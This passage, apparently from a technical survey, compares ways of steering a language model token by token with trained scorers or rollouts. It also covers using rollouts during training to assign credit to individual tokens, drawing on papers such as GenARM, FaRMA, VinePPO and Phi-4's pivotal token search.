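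These experiments don't include token-by-token rollouts, but the argument about β partly applies to them. Transfer Q\* keeps α fixed, so averaging more rollouts per candidate makes the scores more accurate without changing the method's objective. DeAL always picks the candidate with the highest total, so a longer shortlist gives it more chances to pick a token whose rollout the reward model overrates. Neither paper plots human-judged or checkable quality against the amount of search, so it is unknown whether more search eventually lowers quality, or at what point.

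### A fair test of full rollouts

None of these studies compares full rollouts at every token with best-of-N for the same number of generated tokens. The power-sampling experiments by Ji and colleagues, described earlier, come closest among later work on tasks with checkable answers, but they used rollouts to choose among blocks of text and had no reward model.

The models are also small and old by current standards. DeAL's test models often failed to use four given words in a sentence or to keep a summary to ten words. A current model would probably do both when asked, so the search would have little to improve. These experiments don't test whether rollouts help a strong model with a harder requirement.

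A fair test would use the same language model and reward model for both methods, and would let every rollout run to the end. It would report best-of-N results for several values of N up to 635, since the largest N may not give the best answers. People, a checking program or a separately trained reward model would judge the answers. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured, generating 300 answers of 128 tokens with full rollouts would take about 34 hours on one graphics card.

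## Replacing rollouts with a model trained to score the next token

If a second user asks about red wine on a carpet, the rollout procedure has to generate and score the same kinds of continuations again. A developer can avoid this repetition by training a model once to predict how good each next token is. Generation then requires running roughly one extra model, with no rollouts.

The time GenARM saves during generation can quickly make up for the time spent training its scorer. Xu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter scorer in 12,162 seconds, or about 3.4 hours. An outcome reward model of the same size took 11,722 seconds on the same data, so a developer who has to train one or the other spends only 4% longer on the scorer. For a developer who already has an outcome reward model, the full 3.4 hours is extra. At the generation speeds given earlier, GenARM saves 123 seconds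 per 128-token answer over Transfer Q\* with 20-token rollouts. On similar hardware, that developer would recover the 3.4 hours after about 100 answers.

Deciding what the scorer should predict is harder. The training data contain one label or reward for each whole answer, and the several ways to turn that into token scores don't always give the highest score to the same token.

### Controlled Decoding: learning the average reward

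Mudgal and colleagues train their scorer V to predict a prefix's average reward, as described earlier. In the simpler of their two versions, CD-FUDGE, the reference model writes a complete answer to each training prompt and a reward model scores it. Training then pulls the prediction for every prefix of that answer towards the final reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FUDGE}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

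Here $y_{\le t}$ is the first t tokens of the answer. This works because the mean is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. In the question about 91, the best single prediction for "No" is its expected reward, 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Each training answer acts as one noisy rollout for all its prefixes, and the network averages over similar prefixes.

The other version, CD-Q, replaces the final reward with a target that looks only one token ahead:

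$$v_t = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if the answer ends at position } t \\ \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V(x, y_{\le t}, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each update moves the prediction for a prefix towards the average prediction for its possible next tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Over many updates, information about the final reward spreads backwards from the end of the answer. The training answers can come from any source, but the developer needs the reference model's next-token probabilities to compute the targets.

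In token-by-token steering, both versions gave a better balance between reward and KL divergence than DPO when the reward was the length of the answer, but they offered little improvement for helpful and harmless replies. The same scorers worked much better at choosing among whole blocks of text. Best-of-N still beat them, and shorter blocks generally gave worse results.

The scorers' inaccuracy may explain part of this. On complete HH-RLHF answers, the original reward model picked the preferred answer 71% of the time and the two scorers 63%, so even on complete answers the scorers lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training data. An error of this size matters more when comparing two tokens than when comparing two blocks, because the true difference between tokens is usually smaller.

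The average reward depends on the reference model, so in principle a new reference model needs a new scorer. But a CD-Q scorer trained for one of Google's PaLM 2 models steered two others about as well as best-of-N, without retraining.

### PARGS: preference labels for unfinished answers

PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling) is the remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose for reward models that score fragments badly. It trains the reward model on fragments directly. The developer cuts both answers in a preference pair after i tokens and applies the usual preference loss to what remains:

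$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{w,\le i}) - r(x, y_{l,\le i})\big)$$

Each fragment gets the label of its complete answer. Many of these labels are uninformative, since two answers may open with the same words. With enough data, the difference between two scores reflects how often answers that begin with one fragment beat answers that begin with the other. That frequency depends on which answers are in the training data.

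*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later showed how this can go wrong. Suppose people prefer "Blot with a damp cloth" to "Use a carpet cleaner", and prefer "Use a carpet cleaner" to two bad answers that begin with "Blot". "Blot" wins only one of the three comparisons, so a perfectly trained PARGS scorer would rank it below "Use", even though the best answer begins with "Blot".

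The table gives average rewards on 100 prompts per dataset. A separate reward model scored the answers, and rewards in different columns aren't comparable.

| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF replies | UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
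| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries. On HH-RLHF, its lead of 0.09 is smaller than the standard error of either average. Best-of-10 was far ahead on both tasks, and GPT-4 preferred best-of-10's replies to those of PARGS slightly more than half the time.

Best-of-10 used more computation than PARGS. PARGS runs its scorer separately on each of ten candidates, but on HH-RLHF the scorer was about 20 times smaller than the language model. The researchers estimate that scoring added 47% to the arithmetic of ordinary generation, while best-of-10 added 900%. PARGS added 430% in the summary test, where the language model was small and the scorer was similar in size.

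### GenARM: a reward built from token log-probabilities

GenARM scores every possible next token in one pass. Its scorer has the architecture of a language model, which already outputs one probability per vocabulary token. Xu and colleagues define the reward of an answer as its log-probability under this scorer, $\pi_r$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They train it on ordinary preference pairs of complete answers:

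$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_r \log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The constant $\beta_r$ sets the scale. DPO has a similar loss but also subtracts the log-probabilities of a fixed reference model, which ties the result to that model. GenARM leaves them out, so one scorer can guide several language models. At generation time, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities:

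$$\pi(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\; \pi_r(z \mid s)^{1/\beta}$$

In one example, a scorer trained on harmlessness data gave high values to "respect" and "kind" and low values to "ignore" and "cruel".

#### What the expressiveness theorem proves

Requiring the reward to be a log-probability might seem to rule out some preferences. Xu and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Take any reward r and define

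$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')}}$$

This is the logarithm of a probability distribution over answers. It differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, so it gives the same preferences between answers and the same distribution π\*. Every reward therefore has an equivalent in GenARM's form, and GenARM also proves that this equivalent is unique.

The theorem is about whole answers. Splitting $\hat r$ into token terms gives

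$$\pi_r(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \sum_c e^{\,r(s+z+c)}$$

where c runs over all possible continuations. The exact next-token rule has a similar sum, but it weights each continuation by the probability that the reference model would write it. GenARM's token terms count them all equally.

In the question about 91, where the three answers have rewards of 0, −1 and 3, the theorem's scorer gives "No" a probability of 95%. The original reference model is evenly split between "Yes" and "No", so GenARM's rule at β = 1 also chooses "No" 95% of the time. The exact rule chose "No" 89% of the time with that model and only 43% with the weaker one. GenARM's figure is 95% with both because its scorer doesn't account for what the reference model will write next.

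The mismatch is worse with a real vocabulary, because the sum includes every possible continuation and nearly all are gibberish. Unless gibberish has an extremely low reward, it dominates the sum and hides the differences between sensible tokens. A scorer that starts as a language model and trains on sensible answers is unlikely to learn this distribution, which may be an advantage.

The theorem also doesn't show that training finds suitable token terms. In the carpet example, the four complete answers had rewards of 2 and −1 after "Blot", and 1 and −2 after "Use". If the scorer puts all its probability on these four answers, "Blot" gets 73%. But it could instead put 47% on endings after "Use" that never appear in the training data and divide the other 53% among the four answers in the same proportions. With $\beta_r$ = 1, the training loss would be identical, but "Use" would get 61%. Starting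 from a pretrained language model makes such extreme cases less likely, but the loss doesn't rule them out.

Xu and colleagues also offer a more favourable interpretation of $\log \pi_r$. If people judge an answer by how far each of its choices falls short of the best available one, as some researchers assume, then $\log \pi_r$ measures a token's advantage, including its effect on later rewards. But this advantage is for a goal that rewards varied output rather than one that penalises distance from the reference model, and it still isn't the value that rollouts estimate.

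#### A small scorer guiding a large model

The experiments support GenARM more strongly than the theorem does. GenARM roughly matched DPO on HH-RLHF. In the Tulu 2 tests described earlier, Xu and colleagues also compared guidance by the 7-billion-parameter scorer with DPO training at each model size. The guided model beat DPO at 7 billion parameters, nearly matched it at 13 billion, and achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement at 70 billion.

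That figure comes from comparing each model's answers with those of the unguided 7-billion-parameter model. When the answers were compared with GPT-4's instead, guidance achieved 50% of DPO's improvement in raw win rate, and just over 60% after correcting for answer length. These are still good results for a scorer with a tenth of the parameters of the model it guides. The scorer adds roughly 10% to the arithmetic for each token, while best-of-16 requires the large model to generate sixteen answers.

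### FaRMA: scoring a prefix by its best ending

FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment) also scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, but aims for the reward of the best possible ending. Rashid and colleagues impose this constraint on the scores:

$$V(s+z) = \max_{z'} V(s+z+z')$$

A prefix is worth as much as its best next token, which is worth as much as the best token after that, and so on to the end. In the carpet example, "Blot" would score 2 and "Use" would score 1. Training alternates between two losses. One is the ordinary preference loss on complete answers. The other applies the constraint to prefixes of the preferred answers:

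$$\mathcal{L}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[V(x, y_{\le i}) - \max_{z} V(x, y_{\le i}, z)\Big]^2$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the first part of an optimal answer scores at least as high as any other prefix. Controlled Decoding doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one token leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6, while another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding scores them 0 and 4, so the second token ranks higher even though only the first can lead to the best answer. Rashid and colleagues consider this a flaw, because the scores are supposed to improve the model but also depend on it.

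As with tokens A and B earlier, the better choice depends on how strongly the software will steer the rest of the answer. The exact rule ranks the risky token higher only when β is below about 3, while FaRMA ranks it higher no matter how rare the good ending is.

Taking a maximum also tends to select overestimated scores. The model in the summary test has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If the scorer's errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest error would be about 4.5 standard deviations too high, and the constraint would pass it back to earlier tokens. Real errors are correlated, which reduces the effect. But most tokens in the vocabulary never follow the training prefixes, so training does little to correct their scores.

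Despite these concerns, FaRMA did well in tests with small models. The table shows results for 100 Reddit summaries by Llama-3.2-1B and 50 HH-RLHF replies by a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The pass counts include both the language model and the scorer.

| Method | Passes per summary | Summary reward | Minutes | Reply reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | not reported | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
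| ARGS | 657 | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 642 | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding | 663 | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 338 | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 107 | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | not reported | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |

FaRMA was about six times as fast as ARGS and PARGS. The comparison with Controlled Decoding depends on the implementation, because the version tested ran the scorer on each of ten candidates, while Mudgal and colleagues describe one call per token. The rewards have standard errors of roughly 0.15, so the ranking of the best methods on replies is uncertain. With a scorer half the size of the language model, FaRMA took three minutes for the replies, but its average reward fell to 1.41.

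More search could still produce higher rewards. With stricter acceptance thresholds, CARDS reached a reward of 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes and 2.81 on replies in 50 minutes. Some of the increase may come from exploiting the reward model. At the usual setting, different CARDS replies to the same prompt were nearly identical, while FaRMA's replies were more varied than those generated without guidance.

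In the printed samples, a high reward doesn't seem to guarantee a good answer. When a woman wrote that she always had to initiate plans with her boyfriend, FaRMA's summary repeated this, then contradicted it by adding that he was more likely to suggest them. When asked for a guide to being morally good, FaRMA recommended *The Ethics of Autonomy* and attributed it to John Rawls, who didn't write a book by that name.

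DPO also took less processor time to train than the summary scorer, although Rashid and colleagues describe DPO as more demanding to train. The scorer took 70 minutes on four Nvidia A40 processors (4.7 processor-hours), while DPO took 150 minutes on one (2.5 processor-hours). DPO updated only a small set of added parameters, which reduces the work. For a one-billion-parameter model whose parameters the developer can change, DPO gave the same reward with less training and faster generation. A separate scorer makes more sense when the language model is very large, when the developer can't retrain it, or when several models will share the scorer.

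### Later designs

Two more recent methods keep GenARM's rule of multiplying two models' probabilities but change where the training signal comes from.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, apply this approach to models that answer questions about images. Their method, TITA, is meant to reduce hallucinations, such as descriptions of objects that aren't in the picture, and needs no human labels. The model describes several altered copies of an image and merges these descriptions into one answer. Training uses the same loss as GenARM, with the merged answer as the preferred one and the model's ordinary answer as the rejected one.

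A scorer with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.4 hours to train. When it guided LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 48.8% to 20.3%. SeVa, a method that retrains the model itself, reached 20.5% after 7.5 hours of training. Guiding the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced the share from 37.1% to 10.5% and increased the time per answer from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. Critic-V, which gives feedback on longer passages, took 7.9 seconds per answer and reached 18.1%.

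TITA also handles models with different vocabularies, whose probabilities cannot be multiplied directly. It converts the scorer's most probable tokens to text and re-encodes them for the other model. This conversion is only approximate, because a single token in one vocabulary may be several tokens in the other.

LLMdoctor, from Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, starts from a criticism of GenARM. A single preference label has to account for the score of every token, so training may give credit to neutral words such as "and" just to raise the total. LLMdoctor instead looks for the tokens that matter. It prompts the large model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and compares the probabilities of each token in an existing answer:

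$$\Delta_t = \big|\log \pi_{\text{pos}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{neg}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big|$$

The difference in log probability is 2.3 for a token with a probability of 10% under one prompt and 1% under the other, but only 0.04 for a token with probabilities of 50% and 48%. After rescaling, the method sets small values to zero. The remaining tokens get a positive reward if people preferred the answer and a negative one if they rejected it.

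The criticism still partly applies. The sign of a token's reward still comes from the label for the whole answer, and taking the absolute value discards which prompt made the token more probable. A rude word in a preferred answer can therefore get a positive reward, and a useful word in a rejected answer can get a negative one.

The small model then learns from these token rewards. Each prefix $s_t$ has a weight $F(s_t)$, which combines the rewards so far with a learned estimate of the prefix's value. For every stretch of text from position m to n, training tries to make the probability of writing that stretch equal the ratio of the two weights:

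$$\log \frac{F(s_n)}{F(s_m)} = \sum_{k=m}^{n-1} \log \pi_r(y_{k+1} \mid s_k)$$

A 128-token answer has 8,256 such stretches, but they aren't all independent evidence, because the equation for any longer stretch is the sum of the equations for its single tokens.

On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4o as judge and ties counted as half a win, LLMdoctor scored 62% against GenARM and 61% against DPO. Without the loss on stretches of text, its score against DPO fell to 53%, close to GenARM's 52%. When a 7-billion-parameter scorer guided the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, LLMdoctor's length-corrected win rate against the unguided 7-billion-parameter model was 82.5%, and DPO's was 82.0%. The difference is about four answers out of 805, so LLMdoctor tied with DPO, which is still better than GenARM's partial recovery.

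### What a trained scorer gives up

Rollouts let a user change the reward from one answer to the next, whereas a trained scorer represents one reward and needs more training for a new one. Mixing rewards that already have scorers is easier. Xu and colleagues trained separate GenARM scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness, then changed the balance by raising each scorer's probabilities to a different power. This worked about as well as reinforcement learning, which has to retrain the language model for every balance.

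Scorers also have to predict some things that a rollout can check. When a programmer supplies unit tests, the software can finish the program from each candidate and run the tests to find which versions pass. Controlled Decoding could be trained on past test results, and GenARM on pairs of passing and failing programs. But neither would run the new tests at generation time, so the scorer could only predict whether an unfinished program would pass. Xu and colleagues left mathematics and code for future work.

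A trained scorer can also overrate prefixes unlike any in its training data, and steering pushes the output towards them because it favours high scores. A reward model can make the same mistake on a finished rollout, but it scores a complete answer that the current language model actually wrote. A trained scorer's score may reflect an ending that this model can't produce, as in the example with the weaker reference model.

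Methods that score finished answers can still outperform token-level methods. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combined a helpfulness reward with a penalty for harmful content and used the result in both kinds of method. Best-of-N, which scores finished answers, performed best among the methods that left the language model unchanged. They point out that token-level methods only approximate the exact next-token rule.

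Live rollouts are still better when there is a reliable checker for the particular request and the answers are short enough to complete many times. They are also better when a developer needs the reward for only a few dozen answers or is still revising it, because training a scorer would take longer than generating the rollouts. A trained scorer is usually more practical for a long-running service with a stable reward.

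A system could also use full rollouts to choose the first five tokens of an answer and a trained scorer to choose the rest. With ten candidates per position and a 128-token answer, the rollouts would take 6,250 tokens, compared with 81,280 for rollouts at every position.

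## Using rollouts during training to credit individual tokens

A developer can run rollouts for hours during training because no user is waiting for an answer, and users later get the improved model at ordinary generation speed. These rollouts help the developer work out which tokens made a completed answer succeed or fail once its reward is known, whereas rollouts during generation help choose the next token. In reinforcement learning, the problem of working out which tokens were responsible is called credit assignment.

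The simplest approach, described earlier, gives every token equal credit. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, bases that credit on how far an answer's reward is above or below the average for several answers to the same prompt. If a solution contains nine good steps and one mistake that makes the final answer wrong, all ten get equal blame. Rollouts can help locate the mistake.

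### SeqGAN: completing the text after every token

This use of rollouts is older than today's language models. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a small text generator against a discriminator D, a second network that learns to distinguish real sequences from generated ones. The generator's reward is the probability, according to D, that a finished sequence is real. Like an outcome reward model, D scores only finished text.

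To credit a token z that follows the prefix s, the generator completes the sequence m times, and the software averages the scores:

$$\hat Q(s,z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m} D(s+z+c_i) & \text{if } z \text{ is not the last token} \\[2mm] D(s+z) & \text{if } z \text{ is the last token} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_i$ is the i-th sampled continuation. This is the average-reward token value, with the discriminator as the reward model. Training the generator raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its value. The discriminator then trains on the generator's new output, and training continues to alternate between the two networks.

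SeqGAN values only the token that the generator actually chose, so k = 1 and the size of the vocabulary doesn't affect the number of rollouts. The sequences were also short, and completing a 20-token sequence once from each token takes 190 rollout tokens. Yu and colleagues tested the method on 20-character Chinese poems, among other tasks, and asked 70 experts whether a person or a machine had written each poem. The experts attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's, and 42% of those from a generator trained only to predict the next character.

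The estimator's weakness is that it doesn't compare a token's value with anything. Suppose a strong opening gives a poem an expected score of 0.9 and the next character lowers it to 0.8. That character still gets a credit of 0.8, so the update makes it more probable. Over many samples, better characters get larger increases and end up more probable than worse ones, but each update is noisy.

### VinePPO: the chance of success before and after a step

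Subtracting the value of the prefix fixes this. The difference, called the advantage, is positive if a token improved the expected reward and negative if it lowered it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard training method, calculates advantages with a value network, which learns to predict the expected reward from any prefix. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, kept the rest of PPO but replaced this network with rollouts:

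$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(s+c_i), \qquad \hat A = \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

where s′ is the prefix after the model has added more text. The method restarts generation by feeding the unfinished answer back to the model. To save computation, it does this once per reasoning step instead of once per token, with m = 9, and all the tokens in a step share one advantage. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

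In one example, the problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The model should look for the x that makes f(x) equal to 4, but its second step proposes to calculate f(4) instead. That step gets an advantage of −0.6 and the others get zero, whereas GRPO would have penalized every step.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with a more accurate one from 256 rollouts, using DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems. The value network's predictions came within 0.05 of the accurate figure no more than 65% of the time, while the nine-rollout estimates did so 70% to 90% of the time. Nine rollouts are generally less precise than that. If the true chance of success were 50%, even the closest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, would be off by more than 0.05. The high figure suggests that the model almost always succeeded or almost always failed from most points,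 which fits the paper's finding that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

A second test was closer to the problem of choosing a token. The model wrote five possible next steps from the same prefix, and each method had to identify the best. Rollouts consistently did so with high accuracy, while the value network did little better than chance for most of training. The network had seemed well trained by the usual statistical measure, because it explained 70% to 90% of the variation in values. But a network could explain much of that variation by learning which problems are easy, even if it couldn't tell good steps from bad ones.

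Rollouts made each training update slower but reduced the number of updates needed. For DeepSeekMath 7B, an update took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.51 times less time. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the reported reduction is ninefold in updates and threefold in time. But an average update took 4.75 times as long, which would make the reduction in time only about 1.9-fold, so the larger model's figure is safer to rely on.

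Training can also tolerate noisier estimates than generation can. The estimated advantage is correct on average for any m, so errors partly cancel over thousands of updates, whereas a wrong choice during generation stays in the answer. VinePPO's accuracy rose as m increased from 1 to 3 to 9, but even small values worked.

Restarting from text may introduce a small error. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that feeding the text back can leave the model in a slightly different internal state from the one it had when it generated the text. The survey recommends measuring how much results vary between identical restarts.

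### Comparing a token with its alternatives

SeqGAN and VinePPO value only the text that the model wrote. The generation-time procedure compares several candidates, and some training research does the same. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) defines a token's value as the expected reward after choosing it, minus the expected reward after drawing a different token from the model. Call this difference Δ(z), and let p be the model's probability for z. The value of the prefix is a weighted average of the two expected rewards:

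$$V(s) = p\,Q(s,z) + (1-p)\,Q(s,\text{not } z)$$

Subtracting both sides from Q(s, z) shows how the two kinds of credit are related:

$$Q(s,z) - V(s) = (1-p)\,\Delta(z)$$

The before-and-after difference therefore shrinks as the token becomes more probable. If the right token raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points compared with the alternatives, the difference is 45 points when the model chooses that token 10% of the time and 2.5 points when it does so 95% of the time. This suits training, since a model that nearly always chooses correctly has little left to learn there, but it makes the difference a poor measure of how much the token affects the chance of success.

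*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compares the token taken only with the most probable other token, and only when the model's first choice is less than 2.7 times as probable as its second. Apart from its purpose, this method is the same as scoring a shortlist of two tokens during generation.

Rollouts can also be used to check how well training without them credits individual tokens. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* reports that after updates based only on whole-answer rewards, tokens whose probability had risen had higher rollout values than tokens whose probability had fallen, and that the gap widened with repeated updates on the same answers. Whole-answer rewards thus already provide some token-level credit, so the case for using rollouts in training depends on how much they add.

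### Pivotal token search: looking only where the chance changes

If most of an answer doesn't affect the outcome, testing every token wastes most of the rollouts. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method called pivotal token search, which narrows down the important positions:

1. Take a complete answer to a question with a known solution. Estimate the chance of success from the bare question by sampling completions and checking them.
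2. Compare this with the result of the complete answer, which is known to be right or wrong.
3. If the difference is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise, split the answer, estimate the chance of success at the split, and repeat the comparison for each part.
4. When a part is a single token and the difference is still large, record that token as pivotal.

If one token in a 256-token answer causes the entire change, repeated halving finds it with nine estimates instead of the 256 needed to test every position. The developers kept only questions that the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because very easy and very hard questions rarely have pivotal tokens.

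The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If one token raises the chance of success from 30% to 80% and a later one lowers it back to 30%, a part containing both looks unimportant. The search can also flag unimportant tokens when the estimates are noisy. With ten rollouts per estimate, two points that both have a true 50% chance of success appear to differ by 20 points or more about half the time. With 100 rollouts, this happens less than 1% of the time.

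Each pivotal token becomes a DPO training pair whose prompt is the question plus the answer up to that position. The preferred and rejected responses are single tokens, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. The developers could take both from rollouts they had already generated.

One solution shows why the report doesn't simply train on whole answers. GPT-4o initially had a 31% chance of solving the problem. The word "negative" greatly improved its chances and a later "(a" lowered them again, but the solution was still correct. Ordinary DPO would treat the whole solution as preferred, so it would also reinforce the harmful "(a". The reinforcement would be strong because the model had given that token a probability of only 12%.

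Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. For one equation, multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn is as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model made fewer errors after choosing to cross-multiply. The preferred token is therefore better for this model, but another model might do better with the other method.

The table gives Phi-4's scores before preference training, after training on the pivotal-token pairs, after training on whole answers judged by GPT-4o, and after both.

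| Test | Before | Pivotal tokens only | Judged answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Almost all the improvement in mathematics came from the pivotal-token pairs. But those pairs came from questions with known answers, while the other set used GPT-4o's ratings of answers to different prompts. A fairer comparison would train a model on whole right and wrong answers to the same questions. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from isolating single tokens.

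### Forking Paths: testing every position

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied how often a single token decides an outcome. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer to each question. At every position in the answer, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to detect sudden changes in how often each answer appeared.

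| Task | Responses with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a flipped coin | 0% |
| Writing a short story with one of two endings | 7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

These percentages are rough because each task had about 30 questions. The last percentage also overstates the role of early tokens, since many of the changes it counts came when the model wrote out the final answer. In other cases, a sudden change could come much earlier. When asked about an actress, GPT-3.5 favoured the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until it wrote "Mia" at token 34. After that, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong actress, Mia Sara. In a mathematics problem, choosing an opening parenthesis instead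 of "by" changed the most likely answer.

A separate calculation suggests outcomes are far less stable. On average, a sampled response had only a 13% to 33% chance of containing no token that greatly changed the likely answers. This is hard to believe for the coin task, where the figure was 20% although GPT-3.5's answer was nearly certain from the start. The cause may be that Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability, even though sampling already produces probable continuations more often. Probabilities of long texts can differ by orders of magnitude, so one or two of the 30 samples could dominate the result.

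The analysis took about a million tokens per response, or $2 at GPT-3.5's price, and about $500 in total. Ten to 20 continuations per token would have found nearly as many sudden changes at roughly half the cost. Even at that cost, the analysis would be impractical for the hundreds of thousands of answers in a typical training run, but it is affordable for studying a few hundred.

### Segments and trees

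Training methods since VinePPO have mostly aimed to reduce computation by changing where rollouts restart. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer into segments that need not be complete sentences or steps. In one version, a segment ends after a fixed number of low-probability tokens, where the expected reward is more likely to change. Each segment's credit is the rollout value after it minus the value before it. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 6 to 12 percentage points over PPO and GRPO.

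Guo and colleagues can also restrict each segment's credit to its low-probability tokens, which is riskier than using those tokens as segment boundaries. In the Phi-4 example, pivotal tokens were not the same as low-probability ones, and Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and a sudden change in the outcome.

VinePPO uses its rollouts only for estimation and never trains on them. If the model generates answers as a tree, the same answers can serve both purposes. Suppose an answer has three segments of 100 tokens, and the model writes four versions of the first segment, four continuations of each, and four endings for each of those. This produces 64 complete answers from 8,400 tokens, compared with 19,200 if the model wrote them separately. The average reward of the 16 answers that share an opening segment estimates that segment's value. Since the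 four openings follow the same prompt, comparing their values is like comparing candidates at generation time, but with segments in place of tokens. The final segments get the least reliable credit, because each appears in only one answer.

The tree version of *Segment Policy Optimization* beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on MATH500 at token limits of 2,000 and 4,000. Such tight limits favour a model that has learned to finish quickly, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers.

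Other methods use the tree differently. *TreeRL* (2025) gives each step two kinds of credit, one for beating the average of all the answers and one for improving on the step before it. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a single tree may hold too few answers for a reliable average, so it also compares answers across trees. In *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), the model writes several programs for each idea so that one badly written program doesn't discredit a good idea.

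*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that better credit estimates improve training. It trained on eight answers per tree but calculated their credit from all 15 answers in a larger tree. Accuracy rose on three benchmarks, although the number of training answers stayed the same.

A learned value network may still be useful if its input includes other attempts at the same problem. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives the network up to 32 complete answers with their rewards. Its prediction loss falls by roughly 10% each time the number of answers doubles. These answers are all generated from the beginning, so the method needs no restarts from intermediate points.

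### Can rollouts tell whether a step is correct?

Developers also use rollouts to label training data for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The usual method samples several completions from each step. A soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label marks the step as correct if at least one does. To save rollouts, OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first wrong step, according to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025).

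In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tested how good such labels are by training process reward models on labels from different sources. They measured how well each model chose the best of eight solutions and how well it found the first error in a solution. The second score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

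| Source of labels | Training examples | Accuracy, best of eight | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, earlier public dataset | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Rollout labels were the worst for finding errors, despite the larger datasets. They gave the best result for choosing solutions, but the differences were small. A majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, better than any of these models.

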